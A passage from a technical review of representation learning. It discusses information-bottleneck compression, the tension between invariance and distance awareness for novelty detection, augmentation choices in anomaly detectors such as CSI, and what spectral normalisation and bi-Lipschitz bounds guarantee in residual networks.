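The features' information about the input includes their information about the label and the nuisance together. Because the label and the nuisance are independent, this joint information is at least the sum of the two separate amounts. Sufficient features carry I(X; Y) about the label, so their information about the nuisance is at most their information about the input minus I(X; Y).

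Suppose a photograph shows a cat or a dog in bright or dim light, and all four combinations are equally common. The photograph carries one bit of information about the animal, which is the label, and one about the lighting. Features that record both have 2 − 1 = 1 bit left for the lighting, while features that record only the animal have 1 − 1 = 0 bits left and so must be invariant to it. Achille and Soatto also show that when the input determines the label, all the information that sufficient features carry beyond the label is about some nuisance. Sufficient features are then invariant to every nuisance exactly when they are minimal.

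The usual classification loss rewards sufficiency only. The information bottleneck, a training objective that Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999, adds a penalty for information about the input:

H(Y | Z) + β I(Z; X),

where H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the features are known, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Achille and Soatto argue that ordinary training has a similar effect without an explicit penalty, because pooling and random noise restrict how much information passes from one layer to the next. If the last layer is still sufficient, it is at least as insensitive to nuisances as the layers before it.

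This theory measures information over the training distribution, which is an important limit for novelty detection. A minimal representation of cats and dogs needs only two values for all the training photographs, but the theory does not determine which value an aeroplane gets. It might get the value for "dog" or one that no training photograph has.

### Do trained networks compress?

Whether real networks approach minimality is disputed. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that small networks train in two phases, first gaining information about the label and then losing information about the input, which is called compression. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) still treats this as a good description. But *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) recounts later experiments in which compression depended on the activation function,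 the nonlinear function applied to each unit's output. Networks using the S-shaped tanh function compressed, while those using ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, performed well on new data without compressing. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) report in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* that another group then found compression with ReLU too, on tasks whose inputs contained irrelevant information.

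Much of the disagreement comes from how mutual information is measured. In a network without randomness, the mutual information between a continuous input and the features is typically infinite, because a real number can encode unlimited detail. Researchers get a finite estimate by sorting feature values into bins. With bins 0.1 wide, 0.51 and 0.52 count as the same value, although a computer can tell them apart. When features gather into tight clusters, they occupy fewer bins and the estimate falls, even if no information has been lost. Geiger (2020) concludes in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* that many reports of compression are better explained as geometric clustering. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) makes the same point about binned estimates.

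Clustering itself affects distance scores because it reduces the distances they measure, and the effect depends on the metric. If a network shrinks all differences along one feature axis a hundredfold, that axis contributes almost nothing to Euclidean distance, but Mahalanobis distance stays the same, as it does under a change of units.

In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) avoided the measurement problem by training 375 networks whose hidden units output only 0 or 1, which keeps the information finite. They restricted their analysis to layers small enough to measure reliably, about ten units for 10,000 test images. In most of these experiments, the information fell by at least 25 per cent from its peak by the end of training. One network trained on handwritten digits ended with slightly more than 3.3 bits, the amount needed to tell ten digits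 apart. Its features had mostly collapsed to one pattern per digit, which is close to the theory's minimal representation. However, networks that compressed more did not consistently classify better. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier work that networks can perform well without clear compression and can compress while performing badly.

Spiridonov and colleagues measured how well a linear decoder can reconstruct the patches that enter a layer from the layer's output. They tested nine large image networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In seven of the nine, the share of variance recovered fell from about 100 per cent in the first layer to between 10 and 40 per cent in the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one pixel. Recovery was not consistently higher or lower for trained layers than for layers with random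 weights. The best predictor of recovery was the number of independent directions of variation in a layer's input relative to its number of outputs. Much of the loss therefore comes from the network's design and would occur whatever the labels were.

### Rotation invariance on unfamiliar images

Kvinge and colleagues tested whether invariance learned from digits carries over to other images. They measured how much rotation changed the features and predictions of their digit networks, and of untrained networks with random weights, on several unfamiliar datasets. The networks trained with augmentation had much more invariant features than the untrained networks, and only slightly less invariant features than the networks designed for rotation. Kvinge and colleagues describe the carry-over as mild.

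The predictions gave a different ranking, in which the untrained networks appeared the most invariant. This is probably because an untrained network hardly responds to its input. A network that gives each of ten digits a probability of 10 per cent for every picture is perfectly invariant to rotation and any other change to the picture. The researchers therefore warn that apparent invariance on images from a completely different domain may just be insensitivity.

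Invariance also depends on a network's training data. Kvinge and colleagues trained several networks to classify ships in overhead images, where objects can face any direction. The networks that started from random weights developed more rotation-invariant features than those first trained on ImageNet, which contains very few upside-down dogs or vehicles.

### An augmentation is a claim about meaning

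Choosing an augmentation means deciding that a change does not matter. A rotated photograph of an apple still shows an apple, but a 6 rotated by half a turn becomes a 9. If training pulls the features of rotated copies together, a detector that has seen only sixes will place a nine among them. The same training would keep a system meant to notice accidents from distinguishing an overturned car from an upright one.

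Training data often cannot determine which changes matter. In *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts*, Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give an example with three measurements. In normal cases the first two are equal, while the third reflects only the environment, such as the hospital that produced an image. All the training data come from an environment where the third measurement is 0. An encoder that keeps only the first measurement gives the normal point (1, 1, 1) and the anomaly (1, 2, 1) the same feature, while one that keeps all three reacts to every change of environment. The right encoder keeps the first two, but the training data alone do not identify it, because "the first two are equal" and "the third is zero" both hold in every training example. Carvalho and colleagues therefore train on data from several environments and penalise differences between environments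 in the features of normal cases.

### CSI: pushing rotated copies away

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) treat rotation as a change that matters in *CSI*, short for "contrasting shifted instances". Their method builds on SimCLR, a form of contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each image by random cropping, mirroring and changing the colours. It then pulls the features of the two copies together and pushes those of other images away. For one copy, the loss is

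−log [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σ exp(s₋/τ)) ],

where s₊ is the cosine similarity to the other copy (1 when the feature vectors point the same way), the sum runs over the similarities s₋ to all other images, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss reacts.

CSI adds copies rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treats them as other images. Suppose τ is 0.5, s₊ is 0.9, and a rotated copy is the only other image. If the network ignores rotation, the rotated copy's similarity is also about 0.9, and the loss is 0.69. Reducing that similarity to 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.18, so training favours features that record the rotation. A second loss term trains the network to identify each image's rotation.

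To score a new image, CSI finds the image's cosine similarity to the nearest training image and multiplies it by the length of the new image's feature vector. It repeats this for each rotation, combines the results and adds the output of the rotation classifier. A high score means that the image is familiar.

Tack and colleagues tested CSI on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by training on one class at a time and treating the other nine as new. CSI's mean AUROC was 0.943, compared with 0.901 for the best earlier method. They then varied the transformation and its role. Plain SimCLR, with none of the transformations in the table, scored 0.879.

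| Added transformation | AUROC if treated as the same image | AUROC if pushed away |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.765 | 0.943 |
| Shuffling parts of the image | 0.731 | 0.907 |
| Random noise | 0.855 | 0.893 |
| Blur | 0.880 | 0.892 |
| Erasing a patch | 0.843 | 0.885 |
| Edge filter | 0.850 | 0.883 |

Treating rotated copies as the same image lowered the AUROC by 0.114, while treating them as different images raised it by 0.064. Part of this gain comes from the rotation classifier, since CSI scored 0.916 without it. The features should still ignore some changes. When Tack and colleagues removed random cropping from plain SimCLR, the network no longer learned to match different crops of an image, and the AUROC fell to 0.557, close to chance.

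The CSI paper suggests choosing transformations whose outputs plain SimCLR already scores as unusual. Rotation and shuffling ranked highest on this test and also helped most, but the best choice depends on the data. A rotated piece of a texture looks like another ordinary piece of it, and on a texture dataset CSI with rotation did worse than plain SimCLR, while CSI with noise did better.

### The same transformation can play both roles

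A fixed rule for rotation fails when rotation changes the meaning of some objects and not others. Akhavan Anvari, Kashefi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Enhancing Anomaly Detection Generalization through Knowledge Exposure*. They altered the CIFAR-10 test images with rotation, blur, noise and other changes, and still counted altered images of the normal class as normal. CSI's mean AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.822.

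Their own method chooses the role of each transformation separately for each class. It uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, to compare the features of the original and altered images. Transformations that change CLIP's features least count as harmless, and those that change them most count as changes of meaning. For vehicles, mirroring counted as harmless and a quarter turn as a change of meaning. For fruit, a quarter turn counted as harmless and altered colours as a change of meaning. The resulting detector scored 0.912 on the standard test and 0.882 on the altered images.

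In a harder test, some alterations of the normal class counted as harmless and others as anomalies. CSI scored 0.351, worse than chance, and the new method only 0.548. One weakness of the approach is that CLIP's features partly reflect which pictures are common. For example, photographs of cars standing on end are rare, but that doesn't determine whether such a car should count as an anomaly.

### The choice of augmentation decides which anomalies are found

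Many detectors use altered copies as artificial anomalies. *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter* (Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu, 2022) examined this practice with three types of detector and 420 detection tasks. One of these, the denoising autoencoder, learns to turn altered images back into the originals, then scores a new image by how much its output differs from the input. When trained on images with an erased patch, it detected erased patches with an AUROC of 0.974, but flipped images with only 0.593. When trained on images with inverted colours, it scored 0.970 on inverted colours and 0.663 on flipped images.

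An autoencoder trained on ordinary sixes from photographs of house numbers barely detected nines as new, with an AUROC of 0.549. Training it to turn rotated sixes upright raised this to 0.903, because it then processed each nine as a rotated six, which produced a large error. Rotation helped because the training treated it as changing a digit's meaning.

An augmentation can also improve average detection while making some anomalies harder to find. Yoo and colleagues trained a detector on aeroplanes, with rotated aeroplanes as artificial anomalies. The rotations made it better at detecting birds, frogs and deer but worse at detecting cars and trucks, which it had found easily without augmentation. The strength of the augmentation also matters. When the real anomalies were small erased patches, training with small patches helped, but training with patches at least 60 per cent as wide as the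 image made detection worse than it was with no augmentation.

These results make published comparisons hard to interpret. If researchers choose the augmentation that scores best on labelled test anomalies, they use knowledge that a detector for unknown anomalies would not have. Yoo and colleagues criticise the field for choosing augmentations this way. In *TSA on AutoPilot*, Deforce, Lee and colleagues describe the same difficulty for time series, where anomalies may be spikes, breaks or changes of trend, and propose tuning the augmentation automatically, without labels. *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) does this for images.

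*Understanding the limitations of self-supervised learning for tabular anomaly detection* (2023) compared several ways of learning features from unlabelled tabular data. None detected anomalies better than using the distance to the nearest neighbours in the raw data. The paper's working hypothesis is that this training adds irrelevant directions to the features.

A detector can also look more robust than it is if it was trained on the same alterations used to test it. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) tests detectors on images with changed zoom and brightness. Its full training recipe includes both changes over the same ranges as the test, so the paper also trains a version without them and bases its conclusions about robustness on that version. The full recipe had the higher AUROC on unaltered images, but success on altered images might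 only have meant that the designers had chosen the right alterations in advance.

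## Whether distance awareness and invariance contradict each other

In the earlier example from van Amersfoort and colleagues, the best rule predicts the label from the sign of the first measurement, x₁, and ignores the second, x₂. Both measurements follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the training data, so the x₂ of the new input (1, 1000) lies a thousand standard deviations from the mean. Should a detector flag this input?

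It should if x₂ is a patient's medical value, but not if x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet. The training data can be identical in both cases, so no algorithm that receives only those data can be right in both.

The suitable distance differs between the two examples. For the patient, it includes both coordinates, so (1, 1000) is 1,000 units from (1, 0). For the planet, it is |x₁ − x₁′|, which is not strictly a metric because it is 0 for these two distinct inputs. A feature extractor that keeps only x₁ preserves the planet distance exactly (L1 = L2 = 1) but does not preserve the patient distance at all.

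### Exact invariance rules out the lower bound

Suppose that h(Tx) = h(x) for some transformation T and some input x that T changes. Under any metric, d(x, Tx) is then positive. The lower half of the bi-Lipschitz condition requires

L1 · d(x, Tx) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(Tx)‖ = 0,

so L1 cannot be positive. A single pair of this kind is enough, and no architecture or training method can avoid the result.

Many image networks have no positive L1 even before they learn any invariance. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) proves that a network with fewer outputs than inputs cannot be bi-Lipschitz. For example, a Wide ResNet reduces the 3,072 numbers in a 32 by 32 colour image to 640. But the theorem covers all combinations of pixel values, most of which look like static. Real photographs vary in far fewer independent ways. Paccolat, Spigler and Wyart (2020), in *How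 isotropic kernels perform on simple invariants*, cite an estimate of about 35 such ways for CIFAR-10, so 640 features could still preserve the distances between photographs.

One way to remove the contradiction is to change the distance. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) uses a distance on the inputs that is positive only if two inputs differ in meaning. The bi-Lipschitz condition then requires invariance to nuisance variation instead of forbidding it. However, this definition does not provide a way to compute the distance between two photographs.

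The bi-Lipschitz condition is also stricter than distance awareness. It restricts the distance between every pair of inputs, whereas distance awareness concerns only how far an input lies from the training data. Suppose the training data are two points on a line, −5 and +5, and let h(x) = |x|. This extractor is invariant to a change of sign, so the condition fails for every positive L1. Both training points have the feature 5, so a new input x has a feature distance of | |x| − 5 | from them. This equals the distance from x to the nearest training point (5 for x = 0, 2 for −7 and 95 for 100), so the feature distance is a perfect novelty score even though the extractor violates the condition.

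This works because x and −x are always equally far from the training data. The same is true of photographs if the training set includes the mirror image of every picture. Mirroring only rearranges the pixels, so a new photograph and its mirror image have the same Euclidean distance to the nearest training picture. Exact invariance contradicts distance awareness itself only when the network treats two inputs alike even though they lie at different distances from the training data, such as (1, 0) and (1, 1000) under the patient distance.

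### How much distortion approximate invariance needs

Trained networks usually shrink nuisance differences without removing them completely, so L1 can be positive. The question is then how far they can shrink these differences while preserving distances.

Compare two pairs of inputs. The inputs in one pair differ in meaning and lie a distance dₛ apart. Those in the other differ only in a nuisance and lie dₙ apart. Write fₛ and fₙ for the corresponding feature distances. The upper bound gives fₛ ≤ L2 · dₛ, and the lower bound gives fₙ ≥ L1 · dₙ. Dividing one by the other gives

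fₛ / fₙ ≤ (L2 / L1) · (dₛ / dₙ).

The ratio of semantic to nuisance distance can therefore grow by at most the distortion, L2/L1.

Suppose photographs of a cat and a fox against the same background are 2 units apart, while photographs of the same cat in bright and dim light are 10 units apart, so the ratio of input distances is 0.2. If the change of animal should move the features ten times as far as the change of light, the distortion must be at least 10/0.2 = 50. Constants of 0.1 and 5 are just sufficient, since they allow the distance between the cat and the fox to grow from 2 to 10 and the distance between the bright and dim photographs to shrink from 10 to 1. With a distortion of 4, the ratio of feature distances could not exceed 0.8, so the change of light would still move the features further than the change of animal.

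A distortion of 50 gives only a weak guarantee for novelty detection. A detector is certain to rank two inputs correctly only if one is more than 50 times as far from the training data as the other.

A deep network can become almost invariant to a nuisance even when the distortion of each block is limited, because these distortions can multiply from block to block. If the learned part of a residual block multiplies distances by at most α, the block's distortion can be as high as (1 + α)/(1 − α). With α = 0.5, each block can contribute a factor of 3, so four blocks can reach 81. Even with α = 0.1, twenty blocks can exceed 50.

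The required distortion also depends on the input metric. If that metric divided differences in lighting by 50, the two pairs would be 2 and 0.2 units apart, and an extractor with a distortion of 1 would give the desired ratio of 10.

### Whether keeping a nuisance reduces accuracy

van Amersfoort and colleagues see a potential tension between sensitivity and accuracy, because a network that must respond to changes in the input has to represent irrelevant ones too. In their own example, however, this need not cost anything. Let the features be the input itself, h(x) = (x₁, x₂), and give the output layer the weights 1 and 0. The distortion is 1, a distance score flags (1, 1000), and the predictions are the same as those of the best rule.

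With limited training data, the second weight will not be exactly 0. Suppose it is −0.01, so that the class score is x₁ − 0.01x₂. This tilts the decision boundary by about half a degree and changes the prediction for about 0.3 per cent of ordinary inputs. But at (1, 1000) the score is −9, so the predicted label is the opposite of the one the best rule gives. Keeping x₂ hardly affects accuracy on familiar data but makes predictions unreliable where x₂ is extreme, though the distance score would at least flag those inputs.

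Irrelevant features do more harm when the output layer compares whole feature vectors, as a Gaussian process does. Such a layer predicts from similar training examples, and an example counts as similar only if its irrelevant features also match. For kernel methods that depend only on Euclidean distance, Paccolat and colleagues describe the error as proportional to p^(−β), where p is the number of training examples and a larger β means faster learning. When the method predicts a number, β depends on the total number of coordinates, d, and not on how many of them matter. For one type of rough target function, β is 1/d. Halving the error then takes twice as many examples with one coordinate and 1,024 times as many with ten, even if nine of the ten are irrelevant.

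Irrelevant coordinates hurt classification much less. If the label depends on one coordinate and the kernel is wide compared with the spread of the data, β is d/(3d − 2) for a common kernel. That is 0.5 for two coordinates and never falls below one third, so halving the error takes at most about 8 times as many examples. Shrinking the irrelevant coordinates still reduces the error. With two coordinates, dividing the irrelevant one by 4 halves it. A very narrow kernel behaves like a nearest-neighbour rule, and β is again about 1/d.

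Neural networks can learn to do this shrinking themselves. In *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets*, Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues (2020) studied a task very similar to van Amersfoort and colleagues' example, with Gaussian inputs and a label that depends only on x₁. Their networks had one hidden layer of 10,000 units, and they controlled how much the weights changed during training by changing the scale of the output. When the weights stayed almost fixed, the network acted like a fixed kernel. When the weights changed substantially, those on the irrelevant coordinates shrank relative to those on x₁, by a factor that grew roughly as √p. For two coordinates, their theory gives a β of 0.5 when the weights stay almost fixed and 0.75 when they change substantially, so a hundred times more data would divide the error by 10 in the first case and by about 32 in the second.

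Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues also shrank the irrelevant coordinates by hand before training a network of the fixed kind. This network performed about as well as one that learned to shrink them, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the compression.

This compression is incomplete, and how much it harms novelty detection depends on the score used. With 10,000 training examples, √p is 100, so the network's first layer shrinks x₂ about a hundredfold and (1, 1000) becomes roughly equivalent to (1, 10). Euclidean distance still flags this input, because training values of x₁ rarely exceed 3. But an x₂ of 50, which is also extremely unlikely for a Gaussian measurement, shrinks to 0.5 and looks ordinary. Mahalanobis distance is unaffected by such rescaling and would still place it 50 standard deviations from the mean.

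Jimenez and Katzfuss describe a related trade-off between the layers of a single network. They measure collapse by the share of a layer's feature variance that lies within classes, and treat any layer with a share below 0.2 as collapsed. If the variance between classes is nine times the variance within them, the share is 0.1. They measure accuracy by how often the nearest class mean gives the right label. Deeper layers tend to classify better by this rule but have less variation within classes. The rule compares whole feature vectors, so it benefits from compression just as a kernel does. However, the share counts all variation within a class alike, so it falls in the same way whether a layer discards the lighting in a photograph of a dog or the dog's breed.

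### The cost in trained networks

van Amersfoort and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy in their classifier based on distances to class centres. They added a penalty that discourages the output from responding either too weakly or too strongly to small changes in the input. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered accuracy from 94.2 to 93.2 per cent and raised the AUROC for detecting photographs of house numbers from 0.861 to 0.927. On small pictures of clothing, the weakest penalty left accuracy at 92.4 per cent and raised the AUROC for detecting handwritten digits from 0.948 to 0.955. The strongest lowered accuracy to 91.9 per cent and the AUROC to 0.934.

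These figures do not show how much preserving all distances would hurt performance. The penalty acts on the gradient of a single number, the sum of the classifier's similarities to all the class centres. It does not apply to changes to the image that leave this number the same, so the features could still collapse in those directions. van Amersfoort and colleagues describe their explanation of why the penalty helps as speculative.

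In tabular data, preserving distances can go together with better predictions. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) compared eight neural-network methods with and without spectral normalisation on 13 datasets with real inputs and artificial numerical targets. They measured distance preservation as the rank correlation between input distance and feature distance among the closest quarter of input pairs. Spectral normalisation raised this correlation by 0.21 on average and reduced prediction error by 43%.

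The researchers also tested strong weight decay, a standard way to keep a network's weights small. It left the correlation almost unchanged and reduced the error by only 17%. Ordinary regularisation therefore does not reproduce the whole gain, although this does not prove that preserving distances caused the rest. The artificial targets were random functions of the inputs, so the data probably contained little variation irrelevant to the targets. The result shows that preserving distances need not reduce accuracy, but it is little evidence about images in which most pixel changes are irrelevant.

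### The argument from compression

*Transitional Uncertainty with Layered Intermediate Predictions* (Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2024) proposes that, in general, preserving distances helps when the distances carry information about the label and otherwise hinders learning. The paper starts from the information-bottleneck account, in which the ideal features contain all the information the input has about the label and as little else as possible.

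They then express this goal in terms of distances. They divide the inputs into groups, each with an anchor point, so that no two inputs in a group are equally far from the anchor. Within a group, the distance to the anchor identifies the input. Information about the input can therefore be replaced by information about this distance. The ideal features minimise

Σ I(feature distance to the anchor; input distance to the anchor),

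summed over the groups, while keeping the information about the label. A constraint that makes feature distances match input distances pushes this sum up, so Benkert and colleagues conclude that it opposes the learning objective.

The proof assumes that the network preserves distances exactly. The two distances in the formula are then always equal, so every such network has the same sum and there is nothing to minimise. This step would hold under the weaker assumption that different features within a group always lie at different distances from the anchor's features. The formula would then also cover networks that map several inputs to the same features.

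A more serious problem is that mutual information does not measure distance. The features (x₁, x₂) and (x₁, x₂/1000) contain the same information because each can be computed from the other, but the second pair has almost no spread along x₂. Any extractor with a positive L1 gives different inputs different features, so it keeps all the information whether its distortion is 1 or a million. The information-theoretic objective therefore conflicts with any positive lower bound, as in the proof for exact invariance, but gives no reason to prefer a high distortion to a low one. The compression that Paccolat and colleagues found improved accuracy by rescaling the features, which need not remove information. They call information "ill-defined" in networks without randomness and measure compression by comparing weights.

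Training also probably does not optimize the objective, since the usual classification loss does not reward discarding information. Benkert and colleagues' rule may still be right, but the results on kernels support it better than their proof does.

### Removed data and unbalanced classes

Benkert and colleagues tested their rule on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained an 18-layer residual network with and without spectral normalisation, three times each. On the full dataset, spectral normalisation raised accuracy from 75.93 to 77.41 per cent. It also helped when they removed training images at random.

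They then unbalanced the classes by removing 80 per cent of the training images from half of the affected classes and 90 per cent of the test images from the other half. As they increased the number of affected classes, the advantage of spectral normalisation turned into a clear disadvantage. Benkert and colleagues attribute this to the unbalanced training set containing more information that is irrelevant to the test.

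They compared larger ordinary networks with SNGP in the extreme case, where all 100 classes are unbalanced. SNGP is Liu and colleagues' method, which combines spectral normalisation with a Gaussian-process output. The table gives the accuracy in per cent and the results on the balanced dataset.

| Network and data | Ordinary network | SNGP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers, balanced | 77.62 | 75.08 | 2.54 |
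| 50 layers, unbalanced | 50.63 | 45.75 | 4.88 |
| 101 layers, balanced | 77.26 | 74.38 | 2.88 |
| 101 layers, unbalanced | 49.78 | 44.07 | 5.71 |

The gap roughly doubles when the classes are unbalanced, but its size is uncertain because SNGP's results varied by several points between runs. SNGP also changes the output layer, so the table does not isolate the effect of preserving distances.

Unbalancing the classes changes how often each class appears, but it doesn't turn any difference between images into a nuisance. The features that separate a fox from a wolf are the same whether the training set contains 500 foxes or 100. In the extreme case, half the classes have 100 training images and 100 test images each, while the other half have 500 training images and 10 test images each, so about 91 per cent of the test images come from the classes with the fewest training images. Spectral normalisation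 may make small classes harder to learn for reasons unrelated to nuisance variation. A direct test would add an irrelevant feature to the inputs and vary its size while keeping the class frequencies fixed.

Another result from Benkert and colleagues fits poorly with their rule. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of ordinary networks stayed between 95.5 and 95.9 per cent as the number of layers rose from 50 to 152, while SNGP's fell from 95.0 to 90.5. They relate the fall to the bi-Lipschitz bounds, which become exponentially looser with depth, so that deeper networks preserve distances less well. But if preserving distances reduced accuracy, looser bounds should have narrowed the gap with ordinary networks. Some other effect of SNGP, such as making deep networks harder to train, is a more likely cause.

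### What kind of conflict it is

Distance awareness and invariance provably contradict each other only when the invariance is exact and the metric assigns a nonzero distance between inputs that the network maps to the same representation. In that case, the feature extractor cannot be bi-Lipschitz, but a score can still be distance-aware if those inputs are equally far from the training data.

Approximate invariance and approximate distance preservation can coexist, but there is a tradeoff. A network that strongly shrinks a nuisance direction may miss outliers along it, while a network that preserves that direction may need more training data if its output layer compares whole feature vectors. A linear output layer can avoid most of this tradeoff by giving the nuisance a weight near 0. No experiment described here measures the size of the tradeoff for images by changing only the amount of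 nuisance variation.

Features that discard x₂ lose the patient distance but preserve the planet distance perfectly, so distance awareness and invariance conflict over (1, 1000) under the patient distance but not under the planet distance.

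## What distance-preserving training keeps in practice

The more strictly training enforces the lower bound on feature distances, the less a network can shrink nuisance variation. The two usual methods are spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances, and gradient penalties, which raise the loss when the output responds too strongly or too weakly to small changes in the input. Both constrain the network much less than the bi-Lipschitz condition that motivates them.

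### What the bounds for residual blocks allow

Take a residual block f(x) = x + r(x), whose learned part r multiplies distances by at most α. The smallest such α is the Lipschitz constant of r. For two inputs a distance d apart, the outputs differ by the sum of two vectors: x − x′, of length d, and r(x) − r(x′), of length at most αd. By the triangle inequality, the second vector can add at most its own length to the first or cancel that much of it. With α below 1, this gives

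(1 − α)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)‖x − x′‖.

Neither bound can be improved, because r(x) = αx reaches the upper one and r(x) = −αx reaches the lower one. An appendix to *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* wrongly gives the lower bound as 1/(1 + α), although the paper's main proof uses the correct 1 − α. With α = 0.9, choosing r(x) = −0.9x shrinks every distance to 10 per cent of its original value, whereas the appendix's formula gives a minimum of 53 per cent.

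The bounds on distance multiply from block to block. With α = 0.9, they allow a network of ten blocks to stretch one measurement by a factor of up to 1.9¹⁰, or about 613, and shrink another to as little as 0.1¹⁰, or one ten-billionth, of its size. If the second measurement held the patient's extreme value of 1,000 from the earlier example, that value could become 0.0000001, too small to noticeably change any Euclidean distance score.

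Common settings do not provide even this guarantee. Earlier work on distance-aware networks typically set the limit between 3 and 6, because looser limits worked better in experiments. Once α can reach 1, the limit permits r(x) = −x, which makes the block output zero for every input. The bound therefore does not explain any collapse that spectral normalisation prevents at these settings.

### Fewer features than pixels

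As noted earlier, *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* shows that a network with fewer outputs than inputs cannot be bi-Lipschitz. This follows from a theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer. A bi-Lipschitz map is continuous and never gives two inputs the same output, and Brouwer's theorem implies that no such map exists from a space into one with fewer dimensions.

The paper also sketches how to find distant inputs with nearly identical features. At each point, a network with 3,072 inputs and 640 features has at least 2,432 independent directions in which a tiny step barely changes the features. A step of length ε changes them by an amount proportional to ε². Covering a distance of 10 in steps of 0.01 takes 1,000 steps and changes the features by about 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1, up to a constant. Steps a tenth as long reduce the total to about 0.01, and still shorter steps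 can bring the features at the two ends of the path arbitrarily close together.

A network can still preserve distances within a smaller set of inputs. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result about random projections of finite sets, guarantees a linear map from 3,072 numbers to 640 that keeps every distance among the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images between 0.7 and 1.23 times its original value. A map can also preserve distances along a surface with few dimensions, and real photographs probably lie close to one. Liu and colleagues' condition is therefore achievable if it has to hold only for such inputs.

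Preserving distances only on the surface containing the data is less helpful for novelty detection. Dropping the height coordinate preserves all distances between points on a flat floor, but it also moves a ceiling lamp to the floor beneath it. An unfamiliar input can be moved in the same way. A map that preserves distances on a surface containing all photographs will keep an aeroplane away from the cats and dogs, but if the surface contains only photographs of cats and dogs, the map may place the aeroplane among them.

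### Which distances survive downsampling

Image networks reduce the number of values mainly by downsampling. A typical downsampling layer applies a filter at every position and then keeps every second result in each direction. Suppose the results in one row are 1, 0, 1, 0. Keeping the first and third gives 1, 1, the same as for a row of 1, 1, 1, 1. Blurring the row first also loses information, because it turns the alternating row into a uniform 0.5, the same as a plain grey row.

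Which parts of an image survive depends on their frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes across the whole picture (low frequencies) to differences between neighbouring pixels (high frequencies). Halving the resolution twice leaves one value for every four pixels in each direction, which is enough to record waves at least eight pixels long. Shorter waves disappear or turn into false long ones.

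*Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* argues that spectral normalisation protects the low-frequency part of input distances. Its theorem requires α below 1 and two images whose difference is stronger in the low-frequency band than in any other band of the same width. Filters scale each frequency separately, so under this limit they cannot increase the low-frequency difference. ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, mixes frequencies, but the paper's key lemma states that this mixing cannot increase the low-frequency difference either. The learned part r therefore shrinks low-frequency distances, so by the triangle inequality the block keeps a positive share of them. Extending this result to a whole network requires assuming that low frequencies also dominate the differences between feature maps at each stage.

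The lemma is false as stated. Its proof treats frequency components as amounts that only add up, but they can also cancel. One counterexample uses two rows of four values, x = (1, 1, 1, −1.9) and y = (0, 0, 0, −1). Their difference is (1, 1, 1, −0.9). Its lowest frequency component, the sum of the four values, has a strength of 2.1, and the other three each have a strength of 1.9, so the condition holds. With r(x) = −0.7 · ReLU(x), for which α is 0.7, the block's outputs are (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, −1.9) and (0, 0, 0, −1). Both have an average of −0.25, so a layer that averages the four values gives the two inputs the same feature. The theorem fails with the lemma, so any support for it has to come from experiments.

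The researchers trained small Wide ResNets on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, with 25 runs for each limit. They measured how often low frequencies dominated and how often r shrank the low-frequency distances, as the theorem predicts.

| Limit on α | Low frequencies dominate: images | Low frequencies dominate: features after each block | Prediction holds: block 1 | Prediction holds: block 2 | Prediction holds: blocks 3 and 4 |
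|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 86% | 18–48% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 86% | 24–53% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 86% | 24–53% | 95% | 92% | 100% |
| 9 | 86% | 25–54% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| None | 86% | 24–53% | 100% | 86% | 100% |

The prediction holds far more often than the condition that is supposed to explain it, and almost as often without spectral normalisation as with it. On handwritten digits, it held in the first block for 60 per cent of pairs without a spectral normalisation limit and for 55 to 69 per cent with limits from 3 to 9. On CIFAR-10, with a larger network, it held for all pairs at every setting, including no limit. Preserving low frequencies therefore seems to be mostly a property of trained residual networks, and the limits that people use in practice add little.

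The perfect results at 0.9 may be automatic. The paper gives two forms of the check, and in one of them the filter that removes high frequencies is applied before r. In that form, any r with α below 1 passes for every pair, by the definition of α.

### Whether low frequencies carry the meaning

Low-frequency distance does not separate meaningful differences from nuisance ones. Brightening a whole photograph is usually a nuisance change, but it affects only the lowest frequency, so downsampling preserves it fully. If the strokes of a digit on a distant road sign are one pixel wide, much of the difference between that digit and another lies in frequencies that downsampling can remove.

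For other changes, frequency better predicts how much survives. Random pixel noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so halving the resolution twice in each direction leaves only about a sixteenth of its squared strength, but the outline of a large animal survives well.

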